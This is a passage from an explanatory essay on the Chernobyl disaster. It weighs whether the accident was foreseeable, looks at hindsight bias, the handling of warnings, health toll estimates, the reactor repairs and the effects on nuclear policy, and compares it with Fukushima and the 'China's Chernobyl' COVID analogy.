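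### Was the accident bound to happen?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*, published two years before Chernobyl, that some technologies will have disasters however well people run them. He called a system complex if its parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. A system that is both will sooner or later suffer a "system accident", in which several small failures combine in a way that operators cannot understand at the time. A dam, by contrast, is simple, so if it bursts, a component has failed and everyone can see how.

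MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the second edition of Charles Perrow's book of the same name, counted Chernobyl among the disasters that had supported Perrow's argument. The control room that night resembled his description. Xenon, pump flow, water temperature and rod positions all affected each other, the operators could not see how, and the reactor was destroyed within seconds.

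But Perrow used "system accident" more narrowly. He wrote that most accidents in risky systems come from one major failure that somebody could have prevented, and that a substantial minority come from small failures combining unexpectedly. The RBMK had two major faults, both known, and engineers had proposed remedies for them. In later work Perrow expected only a few disasters to be system accidents and traced the vast majority to organisations. Chernobyl was probably an organisational failure too.

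Sonja Schmid, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, gives a different reason for disputing that the accident was inevitable. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she argued that Chernobyl was "not a disaster waiting to happen" and that it occurred despite continuing efforts to improve the reactor's design, operator training and communication between organisations (Schmid, 2011). Her history of the Soviet nuclear industry, *Producing Power* (Schmid, 2015), draws on interviews with its veterans. Volkov, by contrast, wrote that an accident like Chernobyl was bound to occur.

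There is good evidence for the efforts Schmid described. The later units had richer fuel, local power control and more control rods. But these changes were mostly about maintaining even power during normal operation. The emergency shutdown was still slow, and the fault in the rods remained. Schmid argues persuasively that the industry was not idle or indifferent, but Volkov's verdict is closer to the truth about the shutdown system.

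Schmid also rejects any single explanation, telling Kuzma (2016) in *Sonja Schmid on Chernobyl* that operator error, design flaws and bad management are each insufficient because every technology has some of all three and people usually work around them. Soviet instruments were so unreliable that operators could not assume an alarm was real, and their training had to teach them to judge whether it was. Soviet citizens also improvised constantly in daily life, even to buy groceries, so she found it strange to expect them to follow every rule exactly in a control room.

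### Safety culture

The IAEA's safety advisory group concluded in INSAG-7 that the accident resulted from a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. The group had introduced the term "safety culture" in its first report on Chernobyl. In 1991, *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4) defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority. The definition covers governments and lawmakers as well as plant staff.

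Such a broad idea can explain almost any accident afterwards, because people easily take a disaster as proof of a bad culture. It is more useful when it leads to requirements that somebody can check in advance. Steinberg's commission, summarising the idea, said that training should explain why each safety limit exists and what could happen if staff violate it. Chernobyl failed this requirement well before 1986, because its operators knew the minimum margin but not that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

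Culture may also help explain why so many protections failed together. Reason (1998) argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that because culture reaches every part of an organisation, it can open gaps in all its layers of defence and keep them open. The same two institutes were responsible for the RBMK's rods, operating rules and safety reports, so these protections were less separate than they might seem.

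### The case against hindsight

All of this comes from people who knew that the reactor had exploded. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects judgement. He gave volunteers a short account of a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

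Volunteers who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those who believed the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the average was about 21 per cent among those who did not know the result and 38 per cent among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. In follow-up experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or as others who did not know it would answer. They still overestimated the probability of the outcome they had heard.

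Anyone who reads the Kurchatov Institute's letter of December 1983 today already knows the outcome, as Fischhoff's informed groups did. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly for this reason. Perrow added that accident inquiries examine only the systems that failed, not systems with the same characteristics that did not fail. Thirteen other RBMKs were in service at the end of 1985, and none of them exploded.

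Officials also had other warnings to consider. An official in Moscow in 1984 might have had reports of crumbling concrete, faulty relays, poorly cooled pumps and ageing pipes. A letter from NIKIET about an increase of 0.03 β, which NIKIET said was already known, would hardly have stood out among these.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) that to prevent the Challenger disaster without hindsight, NASA would have had to attend to every warning that seemed as severe as those about the O-rings. People looking back notice the cost of fixing the O-rings but overlook the cost of addressing all the other warnings.

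An online essay, *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, disagrees, maintaining that no other warning about the shuttle was as severe. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, had raised the problem six months before the launch. The night before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for a delay because of the cold, and the company at first recommended one. NASA questioned the advice, the company's managers withdrew it, and NASA launched. Historians have noted that NASA had never before launched after a major contractor explicitly advised against it.

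The essay is convincing about that last night, when NASA had heard a specific objection to the launch and could have waited for warmer weather. It is weaker on the months before. Boisjoly's anger shows how strongly he felt, but we would need a list of the other problems open at the time to know whether any looked as bad, and neither the essay nor Yudkowsky's passage gives one.

### When does a warning justify a repair?

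The dispute is partly about arithmetic. A repair is worth making if the chance of disaster that it removes, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the cost of the repair:

p × L > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster would cost 100 billion roubles and a repair 100 million. The repair would pay for itself if it removed a chance of disaster greater than 1 in 1,000.

False alarms make real warnings harder to act on. Suppose officials have a file of warnings that all look equally serious. One describes a real fault with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the rest are mistaken. Nobody can tell which is which, so the officials have to either repair everything or accept the risk of a disaster.

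| Warnings in the file | Cost of acting on all of them | Expected loss avoided | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 billion | 10 billion | Yes |
| 50 | 5 billion | 10 billion | Yes |
| 100 | 10 billion | 10 billion | Break-even |
| 200 | 20 billion | 10 billion | No |

An official who ignored a file of 200 warnings would be making a defensible choice but would look negligent after the disaster, which illustrates Yudkowsky's point.

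But officials can usually do something between repairing a fault and ignoring it. Suppose a study costing 5 million roubles could show whether a warning was real. Studying all 200 warnings and repairing the one real fault would cost 1.1 billion, far less than the expected loss of 10 billion. The studies would be well worth the money even if they had only a 50% chance of finding the real fault.

False alarms also do harm that the calculation leaves out, because they lead people to discount later warnings. Schmid described operators who had to decide every day which alarms were real, and people in that position will sometimes dismiss a real one. People will also soon stop listening to an engineer who demands a shutdown over every doubt.

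The hindsight objection is therefore strong against the claim that Soviet officials should have acted on every warning, but much weaker against the claim that they should have investigated this one. The analysis that the Kurchatov Institute wanted would have taken scarce computing time and specialists, but it did not require closing a power station.

### Four questions to ask of a warning

It is fairer to judge the people who received a warning only by what they could have known at the time. Four questions cover most of what matters, and they can largely be answered from documents written before April 1986.

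| Question | Leningrad accident, 1975–76 | Start-up tests, 1983–84 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the warning specific? | Partly. By May 1976 specialists had identified the void effect and the slow shutdown, but not the fault in the rods | Yes. The Kurchatov Institute described the fault, the conditions and the likely effect |
| Did it reach someone able to act? | Yes, the designers' ministry and its institutes, though not the operators of other plants | Yes, NIKIET and the plant directors, though not the operators |
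| Was a remedy available? | On paper, as a proposal for a faster shutdown system | Yes. New rods would take time, but a limit on withdrawn rods needed no new equipment |
| Did anyone restrict operation until the remedy was in place? | To some extent, with a minimum margin of 15 rods | No |

The warning from Leningrad was harder to interpret because the shutdown had worked there. The ministry did respond, but its worst failure was giving plants the new minimum margin without explaining the reason for it.

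There was much less excuse for inaction in 1983. NIKIET agreed that the effect existed and could have changed both the rods and the regulations, but it failed to impose even its own weak limit on withdrawn rods.

A better restriction was possible in 1984. In a plan announced less than a month and a half after the explosion, engineers decided to reset the switches that set the rods' top position, so that the rods would stay 1.2 metres inside the core. This removed nearly all the water beneath the graphite displacers, where the extra reactivity came from. The drawback was that rods in the core absorb neutrons that would otherwise help to produce power. The plan came so quickly that not knowing what to do cannot have been the main obstacle in 1984.

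The questions also help separate useful warnings from vague ones. The two inspectors are said to have called the reactor type dangerous in 1983. They may have been right, but an engineer cannot tell what to correct from a statement that a serious accident will happen sooner or later.

Warnings do not show which accident will happen. The KGB's warning about a broken main pipe was specific and reached senior people, yet no such break destroyed an RBMK. It still deserved an answer. Steinberg's commission accepted that a large leak could have caused an equally serious accident, and the faster shutdown system proposed in 1976 was meant for that case. An official who acted on the KGB's warning might have made unit 4 safer, even though the warning described a different accident.

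### What could one person have done?

*Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* begins with a guard outside unit 4's control room who hears technicians arguing with Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer. The technicians want to stop the test, Dyatlov insists that they continue, and the guard has to decide whom to believe. The essay suggests that throwing Dyatlov out might have prevented the disaster, but that the technicians would not have received a medal for it.

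The essay's scene of the argument comes from a television drama. One reader commented that no such argument took place, citing an interview with Boris Stolyarchuk, who was in the control room. The same reader thought that if Dyatlov had died that morning, the accident would probably have happened within weeks or months anyway. The writer promised in reply to keep the correction in mind.

An article from the Hoover Institution gives a less peaceful account, in which the reactor operator Leonid Toptunov at first refused to raise the power and wanted to shut the reactor down. The two accounts could both be true, since Toptunov may have objected without shouting. If he did object, he was right, but Steinberg's commission thought that an emergency shutdown at that point would already have damaged the core. If a guard had burst in an hour later and ordered the staff to stop, they would probably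 have pressed the same emergency shutdown button.

The essay offers a better comparison, the 2020 explosion at the port of Beirut. Thousands of tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, had been in a warehouse there for about six years. Port, transport and security officials wrote to one another about it, but each decided it was somebody else's problem or they lacked the authority to act. According to the essay, many of them did have the authority.

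The RBMK letters of 1983 and 1984 were also not acted on, and the people who wrote and received them were the ones who could have changed the outcome. Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, could not redesign a control rod, but he apparently had more than two years to tell his operators what NIKIET had told him.

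## What did the accident cost, and what did it change?

### Deaths and illness

Two workers at Chernobyl died from injuries during the explosion or soon afterwards. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness in 237 plant staff and emergency workers and later confirmed it in 134 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Twenty-eight of those 134 died within four months, and another 19 died over the next twenty years. The causes of the later deaths included tuberculosis, cirrhosis and heart attacks, and radiation probably did not cause most of them. No member of the public received a dose high enough to cause radiation sickness.

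The clearest harm to the public was thyroid cancer in people who were children in 1986. Iodine-131 from the reactor settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroids of children who drank it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so keeping children off fresh milk for a few weeks would have prevented much of the harm. Poland quickly gave people ordinary iodine, which stops the thyroid from absorbing the radioactive kind. Soviet authorities took 36 hours to tell local residents about the accident, and many families with their own cows got no timely advice.

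*Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018), by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), reports nearly 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 in the affected regions at the time of the accident. The committee attributed about a quarter of the cases to radiation, with an uncertainty range of at least 7 to 50 per cent, and the rest to ageing, closer attention and better diagnosis. That suggests the accident caused roughly 5,000 of the cancers, though the range allows for anywhere from 1,400 to 10,000. Most patients survive thyroid cancer, and of the 6,848 cases recorded by 2005, 15 had been fatal.

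### Why estimates of cancer deaths differ

UNSCEAR declines to estimate how many people will die of other cancers. UN Information Service's *New Report on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011) gives the committee's reason as "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions" for people who received low doses. Nobody can count these deaths directly, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Even the larger projections amount to tens of thousands of cases among the several hundred million cancers that Europeans will develop anyway.

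Researchers who do make an estimate multiply two numbers:

deaths = collective dose × risk of death per sievert

A sievert is a unit of radiation dose, and the collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, in person-sieverts. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl: Assessment of Radiological and Health Impact* explains that researchers cannot measure the effects of low doses, so they assume that risk is proportional to dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. The agency calls this a "prudent assumption" for planning radiation protection. The usual estimate, based on people who received much higher doses, is a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert.

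The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* gives collective doses of 156,000 person-sieverts for the former Soviet Union and 163,000 for the rest of Europe. At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, those doses would cause about 16,000 deaths. In his report *TORCH-2016*, summarised by the anti-nuclear network WISE, the radiation consultant Ian Fairlie used 400,000 person-sieverts and a 10 per cent risk, and got 40,000 deaths. Most of the difference comes from his assuming twice the risk per sievert.

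| Estimate | People covered | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and three governments (2005) | Almost 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | About 4,000 |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer (2006) | Europe, up to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
| *TORCH-2016* | Europe | 40,000 |

The Forum's figure is the lowest mainly because it covers the fewest people. The World Health Organization's *Chernobyl: the true scale of the accident* places about 2,200 of those deaths, more than half, among early clean-up workers. The range in the second row comes from IARC's *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, which cautions that its figures give only an order of magnitude.

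About half the collective dose in the calculation that projected 16,000 deaths went to people outside the former Soviet Union. Spread over some 500 million Europeans, it comes to about a third of a millisievert each, much less than a person receives from natural sources in a year. If doses that small do no harm, around half of the projected deaths will not happen, but there is no practical way to find out whether they are harmful.

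*The Left Abusing Nuclear Science* (Mooney, 2011) describes the journalist George Monbiot's attack on anti-nuclear campaigners who put the toll much higher, at 985,000. The method above would produce that number only if either the dose or the risk were about 25 times Fairlie's figure.

### People moved and money spent

The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986 and resettled another 220,000 later. They classified 150,000 square kilometres, home to more than 5 million people, as contaminated. Most residents received modest doses, but losing homes and fearing for their health also harmed people. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes a survey of Ukrainians twenty years after the accident. People who had received an extra dose equal to one year's natural radiation were less satisfied with life, had more diagnosed mental disorders and expected to die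 sooner. A dose that small is unlikely to have caused these effects physically, so worry is the more plausible explanation.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that the emergency response and decontamination involved more than 500,000 workers and cost 68 billion dollars in 2019 prices. Belarus spent 22 per cent of its national budget on the accident in 1991 and 6 per cent in 2002. Ukraine was still spending 5 to 7 per cent in the mid-2000s.

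The site is still not secure. Engineers covered the ruined reactor with a concrete and steel shelter in 1986 and a much larger one in 2017. Arhirova (2026) reported that an explosion struck the plant on 14 February 2025 and that Ukrainian officials blamed a Russian drone.

### Repairing the other RBMKs

Soviet engineers repaired the remaining RBMKs quickly. Within six weeks they had announced the main measures, including the rule that kept control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. They later fitted new rods that had longer absorbers and left no column of water at the bottom of the channel, which removed the cause of the positive scram effect. The table combines the changes listed in the IAEA's INSAG-7 with those in the World Nuclear Association's account.

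| Feature | In 1986 | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra absorbers in a well-used core | One in unit 4 | 80 to 90 |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Operating reactivity margin (ORM) in normal running | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Minimum ORM | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Reactivity added by losing all the water | 4 to 5 β | About 1 β |
| Time to insert the control rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
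| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, removing over 2 β in less than 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | No limit | 700 MW(th) |

The 24 fast rods take 2.5 seconds to insert, but the ordinary rods need 12 seconds. Some accounts wrongly give 2.5 seconds as the new time for a full shutdown.

The most important changes were the fast rods and the extra absorbers, the latter because they reduced the void coefficient. Richer fuel made up for the neutrons the absorbers captured. A total loss of water would now add about 1 β of reactivity, and the fast rods could remove twice that before the ordinary rods had travelled a quarter of their full distance. By 1987–88 engineers at Ignalina and Leningrad were testing the kind of fast shutdown system that the Kurchatov Institute had wanted in 1976.

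Other changes affected what the operators could see and do. The control room gained a numerical display of the operating reactivity margin (ORM), and staff needed two keys to bypass an emergency protection. A new rule set the minimum power at 700 MW(th). Chernobyl's staff had supposedly broken this rule, but it did not exist at the time of the accident.

The IAEA group had not checked these repairs itself, so it attributed its account of them to Soviet officials. It pointed out that plants could lose the benefit of the richer fuel by leaving it in the core longer, because the fuel would then contain more plutonium, which makes the void coefficient worse. The repairs also did not add a strong building around the whole RBMK reactor.

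Chernobyl's surviving reactors kept running, the last until 2000. Lithuania closed its two reactors of the same type, the RBMK, as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia still runs RBMKs, and its newest, Smolensk 3, is due to run until 2050. No RBMK has had a similar accident since.

### New treaties and a club of operators

The world learned of the accident partly from Swedish air monitors, which picked up radioactivity before the Soviet government announced it. Governments negotiated two treaties within five months of the accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident commits states to report any accident that could spread radioactivity across a border. The second treaty commits them to help one another in a radiation emergency.

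In 1989 nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow. Its members send experts to inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults and near misses. This addressed one of the clearest failures before 1986, when Chernobyl's staff could not find out what had happened at Leningrad. WANO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but prevents the public from checking whether they act on the advice.

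The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It requires each member to have a regulator that is effectively separate from any body promoting nuclear power, and to submit a report on its plants every three years for other members to question. The convention contains no penalties, so the only consequence it provides for keeping a regulator weak is questioning by other members.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima

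Before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had a chance to learn from an American accident. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped because the reactor had a strong containment building.

The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania also followed an ignored warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators had made the same mistake. The reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. An investigation for President Carter set out this history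 in 1979. American utilities then founded a body to inspect plants and circulate news of such events, and WANO later did the same worldwide.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island. The lessons he listed were systematic study of operating experience, better training and technical support at the plants, and controls designed around the people who use them. All three were missing at Chernobyl. If the Soviet industry had studied its own near misses, it would have had to confront the Leningrad accident, regardless of its opinion of American reactors.

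After 1986, Western nuclear professionals made a similar mistake by stressing how different the RBMK was from their own reactors. They were right about the physics, since no other power reactor combines a graphite moderator with boiling water. But any kind of reactor can have a regulator that answers to the industry's promoters, and warnings about it can stay with the people who least want to hear them.

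On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside electricity supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators and switchgear. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed its defences for a wave of less than 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, based on a government panel's assessment of earthquakes off the coast. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked an engineering society to study them. According to the government's inquiry, TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

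The Japanese parliament's commission was harsher, calling the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in 2012. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power to the plant. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Under official guidance, designers did not have to plan for a long loss of all electricity, and since 1992 the authorities had left preparations for severe accidents to the companies' discretion.

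The argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight is stronger for Fukushima than for Chernobyl. Experts disagreed about the earthquake model behind the 2008 figure, whereas NIKIET accepted that the RBMK's rods could add reactivity. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable because a sea wall built for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger and came from a different direction. That reasoning is fair for the wall but weaker for watertight doors and generators on higher ground, which protect against waves from any direction and cost far less.

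### The price of fear

The accident also changed how people in other countries saw nuclear power. In Finland, favourable opinions fell from 35 to 22 per cent and unfavourable ones rose from 32 to 44. Italians voted to give up nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chernobyl, and later Fukushima, led the public to associate nuclear power with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people. The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016) counted 409 reactors that started up in the 32 years before the accident and 194 in the 30 years after it.

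Decisions not to build reactors may have killed people, because countries that do not build them often burn coal or gas instead. Fossil fuels cause many more deaths than nuclear power per unit of electricity, even with Chernobyl and Fukushima included, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*.

Makarin and colleagues tried to measure the effect in a preliminary paper. They followed the number of operating reactors in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, and compared its average growth before and after Chernobyl. Each country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year afterwards, which over 38 years comes to

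0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors.

Nearly all of the decline was in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. The economists suspected that fossil fuel interests had exploited the public's fear, and looked for evidence in two countries. In the United States, fossil fuel companies donated more to members of Congress after the accident, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power, which they had not been before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making many more anti-nuclear speeches. They did not speak more about hospitals, clean air or other health matters, which counts against the idea that they were simply more worried about safety.

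The last step was to estimate the effect of air pollution. Satellite data from 2001 to 2020 showed that haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15 per cent after a new nuclear plant opened. The economists used the drop in haze to estimate the drop in fine particles, and from that the gain in life expectancy. They calculated that one plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying this by 389 gives a loss of some 318 million years of life since 1986.

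They warned against taking this figure literally because they had no pollution data from before 2001 and could not put a value on the meltdowns that having fewer reactors may have prevented. The figure also has bigger problems.

The calculation depends on what would have happened without Chernobyl, and nuclear construction was already declining. Builders started work on a record 44 reactors in 1976, ten years before the accident, according to BMK, Austria's climate ministry. The IAEA noted in 1986 that the rapid growth of the time came from orders placed in the 1970s and would last only a few more years. Reactors take many years to build, so the low number of startups around 1990 largely reflects decisions made before 1986.

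The economists' figure of 173 missing reactors in the United States is especially hard to believe. American companies placed their last order in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, an article on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website. Hultman and Koomey found that 40 per cent of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. Scientific American blames high building costs and slower growth in demand for electricity as well as fear. In 1974 American officials expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but 500 would have been enough. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* also lists Chernobyl as one cause among several.

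A simple comparison of the years before and after 1986 attributes every later change to Chernobyl, including the closure of reactors because of Fukushima or old age. The arithmetic also appears to mix two units, because the 389 are reactors, but the 816,000 years of life are the benefit of a whole plant, which usually has two or more reactors. Correcting that alone might halve the result.

An older estimate suggests that the figure of 318 million years of life could be far too high. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power worldwide had so far prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution. If each such death means ten lost years of life, 318 million years is about 32 million deaths, or 17 times as many. The two calculations use different pollution models and periods,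 but 389 unbuilt reactors would hardly have prevented 17 times as many deaths as the 400 or so that were running.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), thought the paper's measure of pollution deaths was on the high side but its conclusion "almost certainly correct": that Chernobyl killed many more people by slowing nuclear construction than by radiation. He is probably right that the slowdown was deadlier. If radiation eventually kills 40,000 people, Fairlie's figure, and each loses ten years of life, the total is 400,000 years. Even if a nuclear plant saved only a tenth of the years of life that Makarin and colleagues calculated, the loss of five plants would take slightly more than that. Chernobyl could easily have prevented five plants, though the figure of 389 reactors is much harder to believe.

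Germany provides a clearer test because its government closed working reactors soon after the Fukushima accident. Makarin and colleagues cite a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who found that the closures led Germany to burn more fossil fuel, which cost society three to eight billion euros a year.

Fear can also make nuclear power less safe. After 1986, democracies built few new reactors and ran the old ones past their planned retirement. The economists estimate that reactors in democracies became almost four years older on average, relative to those elsewhere, and more prone to accidents. They predicted the accident risk from each reactor's age and type, and regulators may have offset some of the added risk with stricter inspections and better equipment.

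### Do disasters change policy?

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called some disasters "focusing events": sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such an event puts a neglected problem on the agenda and helps people who have been asking for change, but it does not guarantee that they will succeed. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led to a major American law within 17 months, after Congress had argued over the subject for more than a decade. Hurricanes have usually led to relief money and much less prevention, partly, Birkland argued, because no organised group was pressing for prevention. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he added that governments can learn from such events but often do not, and that what they learn fades.

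Soviet engineers could start fixing the RBMK reactors within weeks because several of the remedies had been on paper for years. The IAEA group described some as changes "that had earlier been seen as necessary". The explosion removed the opposition to them. In other countries, if Makarin and colleagues are right, the groups best prepared to use the accident included coal and oil interests, which had no reason to care whether the lesson they drew applied to their own countries' reactors. Whether a disaster leads to good regulation, as some people expect with AI, depends partly on who has a proposal ready when it happens.

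The effect on opinion also wears off. Isachenkov (2026) reported in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* that a war in Iran was pushing governments back towards nuclear power.

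## How has Chernobyl been compared with the risks of other technologies?

A few years before the accident, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck began developing a theory of the dangers that industry creates while it makes people richer. His book *Risk Society* came out in 1986. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Lübken, Gallini and colleagues, 2011) explains that Beck saw a new kind of society forming around the risks of modernisation and people's experience of them. Typical examples were radioactivity and toxins in food, which people could not see or taste and had to rely on experts to detect. Being rich or living in another country did not protect people from them.

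Chernobyl seemed to prove Beck right within months. According to Times Higher Education's profile of him, *Only safe in a lover's arms*, the news did not surprise him. He had written that "the invisible hazards are becoming visible". Eurozine's *Commemorating the Chernobyl disaster* uses his term "anthropological shock" for the new condition of millions of people who had to live on permanently contaminated land.

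Beck's theory describes the accident's effects well. Fallout crossed borders, and families near the plant could not tell that their milk was dangerous. It explains the causes less well. If modern industry in general produces such disasters, every reactor should worry us about equally, but unit 4 exploded because of particular faults that its designers knew about. Beck was describing how societies live with danger, and an engineer could not use so broad a theory to predict which technology will fail next.

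### "China's Chernobyl"

In early 2020, as a new coronavirus spread from Wuhan, China, commentators asked whether it would be China's Chernobyl. They were comparing governments more than technologies. The Nation Thailand's *In coronavirus outbreak, China's leaders scramble to avert a Chernobyl moment* (2020) quoted Kerry Brown, a former British diplomat in Beijing, who thought the Communist Party's "fundamental legitimacy" was at stake. In February the virus killed Li Wenliang, a doctor whose early warnings the police had suppressed. The Irish Times' *Coronavirus could be China's Chernobyl moment* raised the question of whether everyone would now see "the lies and absurdities of autocracy".

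The comparison was partly about how secretive governments behave. Asia Times' *Is this really China's Chernobyl moment* (2020) argued that the Soviet Union and China were both too centralised to prevent a crisis and too weak to hide it completely. It added that Beijing could have been open in December 2019 but chose not to be.

Chernobyl was also used to predict the political effects of COVID-19. Mikhail Gorbachev had written that the accident was perhaps the main cause of the Soviet Union's collapse five years later. The Diplomat's *Is COVID-19 China's Chernobyl Moment* (2020) cited this judgement and called the epidemic a similar turning point for China's leaders, though it also asked how far the analogy could go.

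Critics mostly disputed the prediction. The columnist Clara Ferreira Marques called the comparison flawed because Moscow's control had been weakening well before the explosion, though she thought Beijing should still learn from it. Raby (2020), in *COVID-19 is unlikely to be Xi's Chernobyl moment*, wrote that foreign commentators generally failed to see how much real support the party had. Lan (2020), in *Coronavirus not China's Chernobyl*, a column in the state-owned China Daily, accused Western media of anti-China bias. Some outlets may have been biased, but that does not settle whether the comparison was accurate, and people on Chinese social media had made it too.

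Critics of the prediction that COVID would bring down China's Communist Party have been right so far, since the party was still in power in 2026. National Review's *Is COVID China's Chernobyl* took up the prediction again on the thirty-fifth anniversary of Chernobyl. There was also evidence against it when it was first made, because the party had survived the SARS epidemic of 2003, which China's government hid until a military doctor exposed it.

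Air University's *COVID-19 China's Chernobyl, China's Berlin Airlift, or Neither* made a more careful comparison. It listed six features of Chernobyl: a foreseeable flaw in the system, a heroic local response, a cover-up, officials shifting the blame, an impressive effort to contain the damage, and revelations about bad government. It found all six in China's outbreak "to varying degrees". Breaking an analogy into parts makes it easier to check, but many badly handled disasters would match most of these features to some degree, so we can't predict from the match whether a government will fall.

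Li's warning also came after the outbreak had started, whereas the Kurchatov Institute warned about the RBMK reactor's control rods more than two years before the explosion. The way he was treated has more in common with the Soviet silence after the accident.

### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency, a European Union body, has made the most sustained attempt to connect Chernobyl with newer technologies. Its project *Late lessons from early warnings* began with a 2001 volume on hazards such as asbestos. According to the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the first examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm, and drew twelve lessons for making better decisions. The second volume added Chernobyl and Fukushima, which its *Part C* groups with genetically modified (GM) crops, mobile phones and nanotechnology, the engineering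 of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre.

The project was meant to show that governments should act on warnings sooner. It defends the precautionary principle, which many treaties include. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

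In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution*, David Gee lists reasons why action often comes decades late. Companies oppose it to protect their products, politicians think about the short term, and scientists want stronger proof of a cause than a policy decision needs. Governments also spend little on studying possible harm. Over two decades the EU put 28.5 billion euros into research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and only about 3 per cent went to studying their hazards.

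The Guardian's *Europe 'has failed to learn from environmental disasters'* (2013) described the second volume as a warning that Europe had learned too little from Chernobyl, leaded petrol and the insecticide DDT, and was now ignoring the dangers of GM food and nanotechnology. The volume covers most hazards in separate chapters, so readers have to make much of that comparison themselves. Meynen (2013) criticised this arrangement in a mostly admiring review, *Late lessons from early warnings*.

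In *Late lessons from Chernobyl, early warnings from Fukushima*, Dorfman, Fucic and Thomas write mostly about health effects, the cost of accidents and the limits of risk assessment. To estimate a reactor's risk, engineers list the sequences of failures that could wreck it, work out how likely each one is, and add up the results. Dorfman and his co-authors object that the total leaves out every sequence nobody thought of. They also say such calculations tend to treat safety systems as failing independently, even though a single flood can disable several at once.

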